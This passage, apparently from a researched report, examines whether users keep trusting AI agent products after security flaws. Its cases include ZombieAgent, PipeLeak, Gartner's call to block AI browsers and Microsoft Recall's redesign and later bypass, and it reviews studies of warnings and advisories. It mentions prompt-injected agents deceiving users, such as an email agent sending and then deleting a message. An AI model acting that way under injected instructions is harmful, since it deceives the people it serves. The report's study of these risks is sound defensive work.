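If a million people had stopped using ChatGPT because of ZombieAgent, its weekly audience of more than 800 million would have fallen by about 0.1%, a drop that ordinary growth could hide. The Censys counts of OpenClaw for March and October show no sign of a mass departure, but they don't distinguish between loyal owners, new owners and people who have forgotten that the program is running.

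Some people keep using a product because it is useful. An IT professional in Li and colleagues' study said, "Despite security concerns, I saw how AI agents can be highly effective". This person had considered the risk, or at least mentioned it, and still preferred to save effort. Someone who approves commands in Claude Code by habit may not have considered the risk.

Some people keep using an agent product after a security flaw because they have no choice. A salesperson whose company has bought Agentforce, for example, cannot switch to another product in response to PipeLeak. Many users will also not know there was a flaw, since several vendors published no advisory. Continued use is therefore evidence of trust only when users know about the flaw and can switch.

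An employer can also abruptly end reliance on an agent product by banning it. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner objected that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security. The dangers it listed included prompt injection, costly mistaken purchases, and employees who might have an agent complete their security training.

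HKU's *Gartner* (2025), a notice from the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, repeated the warning later that month but did not impose a ban. Gartner's recommendation does not show how many companies followed it. Employees at companies that did follow it stopped using the browsers, whatever they thought of them.

Gartner wanted the block to last until companies could manage the risks adequately. A patch for one leak or for mistaken purchases would not meet that condition. Companies could reasonably ask for limits on what the browser can reach, settings that administrators control, and outside tests, so that a decision to lift the ban would not depend on how employees feel.

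### Microsoft Recall: a stronger vault and the same objection

Microsoft did much more than issue a quick patch for Recall, an AI feature that helps people search their past activity. After a public outcry, it rebuilt the feature's security. Recall is not an agent, since it does not act for users, but it is a useful comparison because it also has access to almost everything they see.

jlund (2025), in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, describes the original design, which Microsoft announced on 20 May 2024. Recall took screenshots every few seconds and stored them in a searchable database. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the researcher Alexander Hagenah soon showed that attackers could extract information from the database because Microsoft had not encrypted it.

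Microsoft delayed Recall's release in June. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* said that Recall would go first to members of the Windows Insider testing programme and would decrypt screenshots only after the user had logged in with Windows Hello, which can check a face or fingerprint. Microsoft later moved the sensitive processing into an enclave, a part of the computer's memory that the rest of Windows cannot read. A Microsoft vice-president told SecurityWeek that users could also remove Recall completely.

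Recall reached owners of Copilot+ PCs, a range of computers built for AI, in April 2025. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026) reports that it had become opt-in. Also in April 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's security office "strongly urged" its administrators to disable Recall, citing "unacceptable" problems with security, legality and privacy.

In May the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots by default on Windows 11. Microsoft had given app developers no specific setting for keeping their content out of Recall, so Signal used a feature meant to stop people from copying films. Signal said Microsoft had left it "no other option". The feature also blocked ordinary screenshots and could interfere with screen readers for blind users, but people could turn the protection off.

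Sahib's *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default* then announced that the Brave browser would also block Recall by default from version 1.81. The ad-blocking company AdGuard added a block too, saying that "the very idea of background screen captures is unsettling", according to Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*. Windows Report's *AdGuard now joins in to block Windows Recall* says AdGuard's block takes effect when a user enables Tracking Protection, so it may not be on for everyone.

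Microsoft had greatly improved how Recall stored screenshots, but AdGuard objected to Recall taking them at all, which stronger encryption could not resolve. Signal's complaint was narrower, and Microsoft could have addressed it with a setting for developers. jlund notes that Recall already left out browsers' private windows by default. Leaving out private messages by default too would have made Recall less useful for finding an old chat, but users who wanted their messages included could have turned that on.

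In March 2026 Hagenah reported that, even with the new storage, a program running under the user's own account could collect Recall's data after the user had logged in with Windows Hello. Neither the encryption nor the enclave was broken, but the program that displays the screenshots was outside the enclave and had weaker protection.

Microsoft closed the report on 3 April because the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design. This reasoning has some merit, since malicious software on a user's account can already read many of that user's files. But Recall gives such software months of the user's activity in one searchable place. Microsoft's documentation said that the design "restricts attempts by latent malware" to take advantage of a user's login, so customers who read it could reasonably have expected more protection. They had reason to trust the redesign more than the 2024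 version, but probably not as much as the documentation suggested.

Recall's history does not show how ordinary users felt. Signal, Brave and AdGuard chose to block Recall on their users' behalf, and all three appeal to people who care about privacy. Low use would not prove distrust either, because fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, as GeekWire reported in April 2026.

Microsoft has since tried a different approach. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an app in testing that saves only what the user selects instead of recording the screen automatically. This comes closer to what the critics wanted than any change to the encryption did. But TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, which covers a more limited feature called Context Vault, quoted someone who had "literally never" wanted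 a tool like Recall or the new version, and no security fix will win over a person who does not want the product.

### Whether warnings, controls and advisories improve trust

Warnings can make people both more alert and more trusting. Li and colleagues compared a notice at the start of the experiment, a reminder beside every reply and an alert that interrupted the user when the agent's output looked suspicious:

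| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder with every reply | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

The alerts also raised the share of people who correctly identified the attack from 2.7% to 17.2%, but most people still missed attacks that the system had flagged. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the exact differences are uncertain.

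Many participants who missed the attack said they trusted agents more after the experiment, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One explained that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as a sign that someone was looking after their security. The warnings raised these participants' trust when it should have fallen, because the agent had just deceived them.

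Warnings worked best when people could check the result quickly. With the interrupting alert, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. People can check a citation quickly, but they have little to check when an email agent has sent a message and then deleted it. This is another reason for email confirmations to show the whole message.

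Explanations have a similar drawback. *CRiDiT* (2026), a small test of ways to match people's trust to a system's performance, found that explanations raised trust in seven of ten cases without making the system more correct. Trust also rose in both cases where people were told how uncertain the system was. That increase may be better justified, since it is useful to know a system's limits, but two cases are very little evidence.

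Unlike warnings, controls can protect people whose trust doesn't match the risk. Lockdown Mode works whether or not the user understands prompt injection, while an Elevated Risk label helps only those who read and act on it. A control can still create false confidence if people think it covers more than it does. For instance, someone who turned on Lockdown Mode might wrongly trust every answer.

Experiencing an attack may teach users more than any label. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90% of participants who had reminders or alerts and noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. Companies could run similar exercises with harmless simulated attacks, as many already do with fake phishing emails. However, the study did not follow participants up, and people's intentions right after an experiment are weak evidence of what they will do a month later.

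There is even less evidence on public advisories. They might lower trust at first by telling people about a problem they had not known about. In Webb and colleagues' game, trust still dropped initially when an explanation was given, but on the simple rating it recovered better after an explanation. An honest advisory could have a similar effect, although a game about a helpful robot is very different from a notice about stolen email.

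Counting advisories can also mislead customers. OpenClaw's developers published hundreds within a few months, while Salesforce had published none for PipeLeak when the flaw became public. The difference partly reflects how much each chose to disclose, but a customer comparing the numbers might conclude that Salesforce had the safer product. If customers punish vendors for every advisory, vendors have a reason to publish fewer.

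An advisory is most useful when people can learn from it which versions to trust. After the advisory about OpenClaw's leaking token, owners who had updated and replaced the token had good reason to worry less about that flaw, and those still running an older version had reason to worry more.
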